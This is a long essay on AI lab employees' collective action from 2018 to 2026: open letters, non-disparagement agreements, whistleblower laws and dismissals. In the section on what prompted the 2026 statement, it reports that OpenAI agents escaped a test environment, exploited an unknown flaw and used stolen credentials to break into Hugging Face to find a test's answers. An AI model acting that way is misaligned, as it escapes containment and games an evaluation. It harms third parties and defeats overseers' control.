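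The organisers of the 2023 pause letter had to check signatures because they at first let anyone add a name, which then appeared without confirmation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was listed but said publicly that he had not signed. The organisers removed his name and later tightened their checks. Some accounts give the letter more than 50,000 signers, a figure that may include unconfirmed names.

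The lab staff who signed the letter are also easy to confuse with those whose research it cited. Its footnotes cite a 2021 paper on the risks of language models, whose lead author, Laura Weidinger, is now a research scientist at Google. They also cite *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, co-written by Margaret Mitchell, a former head of ethical AI research at Google. The organisers quoted OpenAI's statement that labs might at some point need to limit the growth of computing power for new models, and wrote that this point had arrived.

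Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reports that the work cited in the letter included papers by current or former staff of OpenAI, Google and DeepMind, and that Mitchell criticised the letter as unclear. Being cited did not mean that these people had endorsed the letter. IET, the British engineering institution, wrongly described two prominent signers, the university professors Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as DeepMind researchers.

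### Why so few signed

Few lab employees said publicly why they did not sign the pause letter, so their reasons are partly guesswork. The most obvious is that an OpenAI employee who signed would have been asking the company to stop improving its main product, whereas Google's Maven protesters wanted their company to give up one small contract. The OpenAI employee would also have endorsed the statement that such decisions must not rest with "unelected tech leaders", a group that included the employee's own boss. Forum members wondered whether OpenAI and Anthropic had told staff not to sign, perhaps on legal advice, but nobody produced evidence.

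Many people also thought a pause would help rivals. The letter applied to every lab, but critics argued that only OpenAI had reached GPT-4's level, so a ban on going further would have stopped OpenAI while the others caught up. Several labs might then have been about equally advanced, each with a chance of winning and a reason to hurry. Supporters answered that very few organisations could train such models in 2023, so governments could have enforced a pause on all of them, and that enforcement would only get harder. The signatures fit the critics' argument only partly, since nobody from Anthropic signed even though it stood to gain time if OpenAI stopped.

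Some people who took the dangers seriously disliked the letter's text. It called for safety rules that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". One critic did not believe such rules could exist, and feared that if labs adopted some and declared them sufficient, anyone who had signed would find it hard to object. Others did not trust governments to intervene competently.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that pausing "made little sense" in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time well. He argues that the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei had a commercial interest in not pausing, but his argument would also explain why safety researchers, who had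 the most to gain from extra time, were not quick to sign the pause letter.

Not everyone who signed the 2023 pause letter wanted a pause. One signer wrote on the forum that he wanted to get governments thinking about regulation, and might not have signed if he had expected the letter to lead to a pause.

### The statement that lab chiefs signed

In May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the heads of the leading labs signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. James Manyika, who later helped announce the removal of Google's weapons pledge, also signed.

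The lab chiefs could sign because the sentence committed them to nothing. It named no company, set no deadline, and didn't require anyone to stop training models. Bengio signed both documents. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reports that he also wanted more research on AI safety and a ban on some uses of AI.

The extinction statement rules out the explanation that lab signatures were scarce in March because nobody senior at the labs took the risk seriously. It also made it safer for lab staff to talk about extinction, since their chief executive had already done so. But it contained no commitment that employees could hold their employers to, so a lab could train its next model without contradicting it. In 2018, by contrast, Google employees could point out that the company was still working on Maven.

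### "Pacing the Frontier"

By July 2026, lab employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in large numbers. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They argued that society might need "the option to buy time", but that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

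The statement had 1,134 signers when it appeared on 28 July, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). Two days later it had 1,273. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) described these signers as verified, unlike the early names on the pause letter. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement.

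Andrew Trask counted signers on the evening of the launch by searching the web page for each company's name, and compared the counts with staff numbers on LinkedIn. The AI commentator Mowshowitz reproduces his figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

| Company | Signers | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
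| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The method is rough, and Google's staff figure must leave out most of the company. Even so, Anthropic's share was about twice the 5 per cent of Google's workforce that had signed the Maven letter by June 2018. The July statement was also much easier for Anthropic's employees to sign, since their chief executive had signed it and they did not risk displeasing him. At Google, about 1,000 people had signed the letter against classified military work that spring, five times as many as Trask found on the July statement. The July organisers may have concentrated on researchers. Mowshowitz thought they had aimed for senior people, and that far more than 4 per cent of the field's biggest names had signed.

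### What prompted the statement

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces the statement to three disclosures. In April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for almost two decades. On 4 June it reported that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code, and called for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two other companies.

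One of those companies was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models found an unknown vulnerability, got onto the open internet, and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and reported it to the police days before OpenAI realised that its own test was responsible.

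The break-in gave the statement much of its urgency, but the idea was older. Anthropic had already argued in its June research that the world lacked the tools to pace AI deliberately, in nearly the same words the signers used in July. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. The July statement was therefore at least partly a joint position of employees and management rather than a staff revolt.

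Axios describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose there are two labs, and each ranks the outcomes from best to worst as racing alone, both slowing down, both racing, and slowing down alone. Each lab does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race, although both would prefer that both slow down. An enforceable agreement would prevent either lab from racing alone, and the signers wanted the government to help make such an agreement possible.

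The dilemma depends on a lab believing that it would be better off racing alone. A lab that expected the race to end in catastrophe for everyone, including itself, would have no reason to rate racing alone a 4. By signing, the labs' leaders implied that the danger was serious enough to prepare for, but that it did not yet justify stopping.

### What the signers did not ask for

The signers wanted the means to slow AI development later, and did not ask anyone to slow down in July 2026. Some news coverage missed this. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story carried by ABC7 New York, reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. But Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

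This careful wording meant that people who disagreed about slowing AI could all support building the tools. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction" and wrote that labs must coordinate to slow down. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Another OpenAI signer promised followers to fight any permanent pause. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for it.

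The drawback was vague wording. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, accused the signers of "softpedaling". He thought that phrases such as "address emerging risks" let readers imagine today's security problems while many signers had human extinction in mind. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it, arguing that a blunter text would have attracted fewer and less senior people. The number of signatures supports his argument, but a government could satisfy such a modest request without slowing anything.

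John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to begin designing ways to coordinate "even before" the government got involved. This was a request to employers, but he made it in a personal comment, not in the statement.

### What the labs did next

In September, Amodei went further than the statement. He wrote that companies must now improve their models more slowly, though without halting training, and he proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees so that they could check its safety practices, as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far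 as they could verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. According to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the plan. White also notes that Anthropic had recently decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing. Anthropic's commitment to outside scrutiny therefore covered evaluators it had accepted, but not every government that wanted to test its models.

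Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that competition was pushing companies to take risks, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. This is a conflict of interest, because the leading company loses less from a slowdown than its competitors do. It is also a reason to prefer limits set by a legislature, which Amodei later asked for.

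By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. He still considered stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) welcomed much of the proposal but called Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and its strategy contradictory, because the company has to stay near the front to set an example for others, and that speeds up the race.

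It is difficult to say how much the employees contributed to this. Amodei's September essay links to their statement and borrows its title, but he had signed the statement himself, and he gave two other reasons for changing his mind: the sudden acceleration of AI progress since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face. An Anthropic researcher had resigned over the pace of development shortly before the essay appeared, but only timing connects the two events.

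### What governments did next

The American government already had some power to slow individual models. In the two months before the statement, the Trump administration had used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The signers asked instead for an international system that would cover the whole industry under known rules.

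President Trump rejected a slowdown. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributed this to his view of AI as a contest with China, and found Congress divided and inactive. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, reported on 25 September that Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". China was also unreceptive at first, and a foreign ministry spokesman accused American companies of "fearmongering".

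On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six AI companies nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) points out that the accord is voluntary and creates no binding rules.

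The accord does little to meet the July request, because companies that check their own safety are no better able to slow down together. The White House came closer that month when it took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei applauded. Two governments would need some such channel to verify a slowdown, though a hotline alone cannot limit AI training. In Congress, members of both parties backed legislation that raised the possibility of government intervention to shut down dangerous AI systems, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. None of this establishes that the signers changed policy, because the incidents that alarmed them had also alarmed officials.

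### Did the Maven protest influence these letters?

In both the Maven protest and the letters, large numbers of technical staff publicly opposed something their industry was doing. This similarity does not prove that the protest influenced the letters. If it had, there would be evidence in who was involved, what they cited or how they campaigned.

Bengio, the clearest personal link, signed both the academics' 2018 letter supporting Google's employees and the 2023 pause letter. But he was a professor both times, so he does not connect one group of protesting employees with another. DeepMind staff were among the first to object to Maven, and some of them may have signed the later letters, but no one appears to have compared the names.

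The calls to slow AI are more clearly linked to one another. Amodei signed both the extinction statement and "Pacing the Frontier". So did Dawn Song, first as a professor at Berkeley and then as a vice president at Meta. Weidinger, whose paper the pause letter cited, signed in 2026. Krakovna also signed a separate call for international "red lines" on AI, and its individual signatories include other staff from Google, DeepMind and Anthropic. These people belong to a community that is concerned with the risks of advanced AI and has its own history of public statements.

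The pause letter, the 2026 statement and Amodei's essay never mention Maven. The pause letter cites the Asilomar AI Principles, which researchers drew up in 2017, before the Maven protest. Its examples of technologies that society had held back are human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (which can make pathogens more dangerous) and eugenics. It does not say that employees' refusal to work helped hold back any of them. The 2026 statement names no precedent, and signers who offered comparisons in their comments tended to choose nuclear physics. Amodei's essay mentions the pause letter only to explain why he had thought it mistaken.

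The shared tactic is the weakest of the three pieces of evidence. Both campaigns collected signatures, but so do many others, and Google employees were petitioning management years before Maven. The later letters did not copy the Maven letter's distinctive features, which were its target and the pressure behind it.

| | Maven letter, 2018 | Pause letter, 2023 | Extinction statement, 2023 | "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 |
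|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addressed to | Google's chief executive | All AI labs, then governments | Nobody in particular | The US government |
| Request | Cancel a contract and renounce warfare technology | Stop training stronger models for six months | Treat extinction risk as a priority | Help build tools for pacing AI |
| Signers at the companies concerned | Nearly 5,000 | Seven counted at DeepMind | Heads of the leading labs | 1,134 at launch |
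| Management | Opposed | Announced no pause | Signed | Signed, and two companies endorsed it |
| Pressure on the employer | Warning about talent, then resignations | None | None | None |

Neither the Maven letter nor "Pacing the Frontier" contained an explicit threat to stop work. But the Maven signers warned of harm to recruitment, some of their colleagues resigned, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could end the dispute by himself. "Pacing the Frontier" called for an international effort, which no chief executive could grant. Because the demand was directed at others, management had little reason to resist it.

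In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described using recruitment to put pressure on other companies. He asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. After a few candidates do this, he says, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the method but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give rivals a false idea of the practice's importance. If Amodei's account is right, the Maven signers' argument about talent still works, at least on companies competing for the same few researchers.

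The July signers had more of this leverage than the Maven protesters. Several were chief scientists, whom no company can quickly replace, and they worked at most of the leading labs. They could have promised to stop work on automated AI research once enough of their counterparts at rival companies made the same promise. This would have addressed the fear of falling behind, because nobody would have had to stop first. But it would have been hard to organise and verify, and it might have left the field to xAI or Chinese labs. The signers instead asked Washington to solve the problem and kept building the models.

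## The 2024 right-to-warn letter and the protection of disclosure

Employees who cannot stop their company's work can still tell someone who might, such as a regulator, legislator or reporter. Disclosure needs only one person, and it depends less than refusal on that person being hard to replace. A company can give a refused task to someone else, but it cannot take back information by firing the employee who disclosed it. A company that wants to prevent disclosure must therefore do so beforehand, usually by contract. The weakness of disclosure is that someone else has to act on the information.

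### OpenAI's exit agreements

AI companies use two kinds of contract to limit what employees can say about them. A confidentiality agreement covers what employees learn at work. A **non-disparagement agreement** is a promise not to criticise an employer, sometimes as a condition of keeping pay or shares. It can forbid even criticism based on public information. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign exit papers that contained both.

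AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, describes the terms of OpenAI's exit agreements. Departing employees promised never to criticise OpenAI publicly or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the terms, could lose their vested equity, meaning the stake in the company that they had already earned. AIWI dates the practice to 2017. However, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024) quotes Jeremy Schlatter, who worked at OpenAI in 2017, when it was still a nonprofit. He said he had no equity to lose and that the threat applied only to people employed after 2019. His date is probably more accurate, since he had signed an agreement himself.

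Daniel Kokotajlo, who had spent two years at OpenAI forecasting the course of AI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's exit paperwork, which gave him 60 days to sign or lose his equity. The equity made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth, and news outlets valued it at $1.7 million to $2 million. Refusing preserved his right to criticise OpenAI, but he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

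The public had not known about these terms because people who signed could not mention them. Kokotajlo described his refusal in an online comment on 11 May, and six days later the reporter Kelsey Piper published an investigation in Vox. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Sam Altman announced that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity, and Kokotajlo kept his. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the provision for taking equity back, but Vox reported that he and other senior leaders had approved it.

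OpenAI then emailed former staff. It released some from the promise not to criticise the company, but told others only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which left it free to change its mind. Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation nonprofit METR after leaving OpenAI, found the legal status of her email unclear because her agreement required both parties to sign any change. Schlatter's email freed him to criticise OpenAI but not to mention the agreement, so he had to ask permission to say that he had been under one.

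AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed. Only five have said publicly that OpenAI released them, probably because people are reluctant to talk about it. Piper was confident that the company had released most people, since all of the roughly half a dozen former employees she had been in touch with told her so. The main exceptions were agreements in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the person leaving.

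OpenAI kept another kind of financial power over its former staff. Its shares did not trade publicly, so employees could sell them only in sales the company organised. Mowshowitz quotes a CNBC report that in at least two of these sales, former employees could sell up to $2 million of equity and current employees up to $10 million. One former employee asked whether OpenAI would ever exclude people from a sale, and had not received an answer when CNBC published its report.

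### Thirteen signatories and four principles

Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, an engineer who had left OpenAI in 2021, organised a joint letter. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the group without charge. On 4 June 2024 Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) published the letter as *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that without effective government oversight, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account.

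| Employer | Current staff | Former staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4, all anonymous | 7, of whom 2 anonymous | 11 |
| Google DeepMind | 1, named | 1, named | 2 |

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. He said he had nothing to warn about at the time and wanted to show that the demand was not just about OpenAI. No current OpenAI employee signed openly, which suggests that employees there feared retaliation even after Altman's apology. The leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

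The signers asked AI companies to commit to four principles. The cases below are invented to show what each would permit.

1. *The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding money people have already earned.* A former researcher uses published test results to argue in a newspaper that her old employer releases models too early. The company may answer her but may not sue her or cancel her shares.
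2. *The company will provide a "verifiably anonymous" way to reach its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.* A team gets three days for a safety test that should take three weeks. One member reports this to all three, and can check that the company has no means of tracing the report.
3. *The company will let staff raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.* An engineer tells a conference that her company cannot reliably detect when its model is deceiving testers. She leaves out how the company trained it.
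4. *The company will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.* Tests show that a model gives useful help with making a pathogen, but managers order the release anyway and the company has no anonymous process. An employee tells a reporter the result, without the model's instructions.

### Dangerous conduct that breaks no law

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts. An accountant who exposes fraud can claim protection because fraud is a crime. In June 2024 no federal statute required a company to test an AI model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, so an employee who saw managers skip the test had no violation to report. Lessig made the same argument in a CNN article that Mowshowitz summarises.

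Jacob Hilton, another signer who had left OpenAI, raised a concern about the companies' voluntary promises. He considered OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published rules for testing dangerous abilities, thorough and well drafted. But commercial pressure might leave a team too little time to follow the rules, and its members could then complain only to the company that was rushing them. Something similar may already have happened. In August 2024, former employees alleged that GPT-4 had reached users in India in violation of OpenAI's internal safety procedures. Even if the allegation is true, a company does not commit a crime merely by breaking its own procedures.

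A legislature can close this gap by protecting people who report serious dangers as well as those who report crimes. It can also make the dangerous conduct illegal, so that anyone who reports it is reporting a violation. Mowshowitz argues that this makes a safety rule useful even if the government finds it hard to enforce.

### The objection about trade secrets and security

The principle on confidential information drew the most criticism. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI agreed that whistleblower protections were needed, but thought the principle gave safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they judged necessary. He warned that confidential information from a frontier lab could be dangerous in itself. For example, a description of how a model got around its safeguards might help someone do it again.

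Achiam also wrote that lab leaders had long let safety researchers talk publicly about AI disasters, provided they kept the company's secrets. He feared that if that trust broke down, product teams would stop inviting the researchers to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed. She said colleagues had brought her into launch discussions knowing that she might delay a launch, because they wanted to hear serious concerns and trusted her to be reasonable.

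The letter's signers partly answered this objection by accepting that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once their company had one. A company could therefore make public disclosure much less likely by building such a process. Ziegler and William Saunders, another former OpenAI employee, defended the principle by arguing that companies would have little reason to create a working process if they faced no consequences for failing to do so.

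"Carte blanche" therefore overstates what the signers wanted, but they did not specify who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. In practice the employee would decide, perhaps wrongly and with incomplete information. The explicit protection for trade secrets appears in the principle on open criticism, not in the one on confidential information. Mowshowitz supported the other three principles but thought the one on confidential information went too far. He argued that in an extreme case employees should break the rules and accept the consequences, but that companies should at least not sue or blacklist them.

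Disclosing secrets to a regulator in confidence would address much of Achiam's objection, because the warning would reach someone with power over the company without reaching its competitors. Most of the laws that followed take this approach.

### What changed after the letter

OpenAI announced the release of its former staff in May, before the letter appeared, though the release is sometimes counted among the letter's results. Kokotajlo's refusal and Piper's reporting deserve the credit. OpenAI answered the letter with a general statement that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate was crucial. It pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened in April and to a new safety committee, but did not commit to the four principles.

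Some practices did improve. In October 2024 OpenAI published a policy that forbids retaliation and confirms that staff may report to government agencies, though AIWI doubts that the ban is legally binding. Anthropic had used similar non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements. In July 2024 one of its founders said the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones. In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave Anthropic ten points out of ten for stating that such agreements cannot block safety whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google got seven, and Meta and xAI got none.

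Former staff also used their new freedom to oppose OpenAI's plan to restructure away from its nonprofit origins. Fortune reported that Hilton and Kokotajlo later joined Lessig in an open letter against the plan.

In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. The complaint avoided the problem that dangerous conduct may be legal, because stopping someone from reporting to the SEC can be illegal even if the conduct they want to report is legal. The SEC has not publicly disclosed any action on the complaint.

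Five senators also wrote to Altman on 22 July to ask about OpenAI's safety and employment practices (U.S. Senate, 2024). Senator Warren and Representative Trahan sent him another letter, which cited the *New York Times* report on the right-to-warn letter. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote in August to ask about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements, and in May 2025 he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Given that inquiry, the affair very probably contributed to his bill.

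The connection with California's SB 53 is weaker. AIWI credits the affair with influencing that law, and the letter may have helped, but SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, which a state senator introduced in February 2024, before the letter was published.

### What the new laws protect

The table compares SB 53, Grassley's federal bill and the European Union's arrangements, which combine its AI Act with an older directive on whistleblowers.

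| | SB 53 (California) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal) | AI Act and whistleblower directive (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed September 2025, took effect January 2026 | Introduced May 2025; still before Congress in AIWI's 2026 account | Protection for AI Act reports scheduled from August 2026 |
| Who can claim it | Frontier developers' employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors | Workers, former workers, contractors and job applicants |
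| What they can report | A catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | A violation of federal law, a security lapse, or a failure to address a "substantial and specific danger" | A breach of the AI Act |
| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with power to act | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people inside the company | The company or the authorities, and the public in some cases |

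SB 53 has the highest threshold of harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escape control. The definition excludes lawful federal government activity, so an employee who objects to a lawful military use of AI cannot rely on it. But SB 53 also requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Safety staff can now report a breach of that framework as a violation, which covers Hilton's example.

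The federal bill would protect more people, and its protection would not depend on a minimum number of deaths. It would make restrictive agreements unenforceable, let whistleblowers go to court instead of private arbitration, and give them double back pay if they won. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

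The European rules cover only breaches of the law, but the breach need not involve a given amount of harm. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks, so neglecting a danger can itself be a breach. The directive can also protect someone who goes public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent, which is close to what the right-to-warn signers wanted. Its main limitation for frontier labs is that much of their staff works outside the EU, in California or London.

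### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" but did not identify the information or the organisation.

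The researchers denied it a week later in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They feared that the company's statements about the dismissals would make former colleagues afraid to disagree openly. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives the fullest account of both sides. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to ensure that advanced AI could still be monitored, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

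OpenAI replied on 9 October that a "thorough investigation" had found clear violations of its policies, as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can have permission to talk to an evaluator and still break a rule about what to send or how to send it. Without the messages, outsiders cannot tell whether the violation was serious or whether OpenAI would have overlooked it in a less troublesome employee. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, described a similar case. He said the official reason for his firing was that he had shared a document with outside researchers, though he had removed its confidential content. He also said the company told him it would have given him only a warning if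 he had not sent the board a memo criticising its security. The similarity makes the three researchers' suspicion more plausible, but this account too comes from a fired employee.

If OpenAI dismissed the researchers for being candid with METR, as they claim, SB 53 probably covers them as safety staff but does not protect disclosures to METR, which is a private organisation. The federal bill has the same gap. The researchers would have a stronger claim if OpenAI had dismissed them for reporting a catastrophic risk to a manager or the attorney general, but the press accounts describe no such report. The 2024 principles would have served them better because they cover disclosures to independent organisations with relevant expertise, but they apply only if a company chooses to adopt them.

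This gap also affects outside evaluators. In September Altman had promised to give them the same kind of access as employees. Evaluators learn a great deal from the staff they talk to, and staff will say less if they think a badly judged message could get them fired.

### Google's reversal on lifetime silence

Google had a similar term in its DeepMind contracts in Britain, under which many employees had promised never to criticise the company, even after leaving. Sofia Liguori, the engineer who resigned over Google's military contracts in October 2026, broke that promise by speaking to the press. *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (Ette Media, 2026) recounts that her colleagues then checked their own contracts and found the same clause. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens joined an internal discussion,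 and that some compared the clause to Orwell's *1984*.

Google had already made some concessions when the *Washington Post* reported the dispute on 3 November. An executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. A spokesperson said that new contracts no longer extended the ban beyond employment. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), a summary of the *Post*'s story, adds that employees want Google to remove the clause from existing contracts.

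Their demand is reasonable, because the executive's assurance has the same weakness as OpenAI's emails. Google can withdraw it, and it does not help current employees or affect their confidentiality agreements.

Some of the ban was probably unenforceable. British law can protect workers who report a danger to somebody's health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law, and a contract cannot take that right away. But the conditions for going to the press are strict, and not all criticism qualifies. Workers cannot be sure they are protected until a court rules, and few people would risk a lawsuit from Google. One DeepMind employee told the *Post* that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

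Google says it has internal channels for safety concerns, but Liguori's experience suggests they were of little use to someone who objected to a contract. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that a senior manager refused to let her raise Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel, at a team meeting. She also said that when she posted news articles about the project internally, the company deleted those containing the word "genocide", citing "aggressive language".

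Breese credits Liguori with helping to force the reversal. The timing supports this, since Google gave its assurance about two weeks after she resigned on 20 October. It is less clear that she caused the change to new contracts, which Google described only as recent and which may have started earlier. As in Kokotajlo's case, one person publicly defied a gagging term, reporters took up the story and the company soon retreated. Both companies could retreat easily because letting former staff speak did not require them to cancel a contract or delay a model. Google's agreement with the Pentagon is still in place.

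### The link with Maven

The Maven protest also depended on disclosure, since employees leaked the project to the press in 2018. There is little evidence that their example influenced the right-to-warn letter. Bengio supported both the protest and the letter, but he was not one of the letter's thirteen signers. None of the seven named signers appears in the main accounts of the Maven protest, though some of the six anonymous signers could have taken part. The letter has closer ties to the calls to slow AI that came after the protest, as one of its signers, Ramana Kumar, formerly of DeepMind, had also signed the pause letter.

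*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* does not cite Maven in its nine references, which are all to statements by AI companies, governments and groups concerned about AI. Hilton wrote that the group was "following in the footsteps of many others" and recommended two resources for technology whistleblowers, but did not name any earlier protest.

The signers of the 2024 letter also used different tactics from Maven's opponents, who had revealed a particular contract without permission in order to stop it. The signers revealed no secrets, but asked for permission to reveal them in future.

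Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would have protected the people who leaked Maven. The contract was lawful, and they went to a reporter, who is not a permitted recipient under either measure. The 2024 letter's principles might have covered them, if a company accepted that military use of AI was a "risk-related" concern. They could fairly have said that other processes had failed, since their internal complaints had already got nowhere.

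## Whether to resign, stay or organise

A lab employee who thinks the work is dangerous may have no secret to disclose. By the autumn of 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing the danger in public themselves, and their worried employees had to decide whether to keep helping. Resigning takes away one person's labour and sends a signal, while staying keeps some influence. Organising lets colleagues bargain together, but only if there are enough of them and the law protects them. People at the leading labs tried all three that autumn, and they argued fiercely because many on each side believed that the other's choice made a catastrophe more likely.

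### The case for resigning

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, puts the burden of proof on those who stay. He argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have an extremely good reason to continue, and should ideally tell everyone else to stop too.

Resigning can also make a warning more persuasive, because outsiders have more reason to believe someone who has given up a very well-paid job over it. A worried employee who stays gives the company their skill and some credibility, since managers can point to such people as proof that they take the risks seriously.

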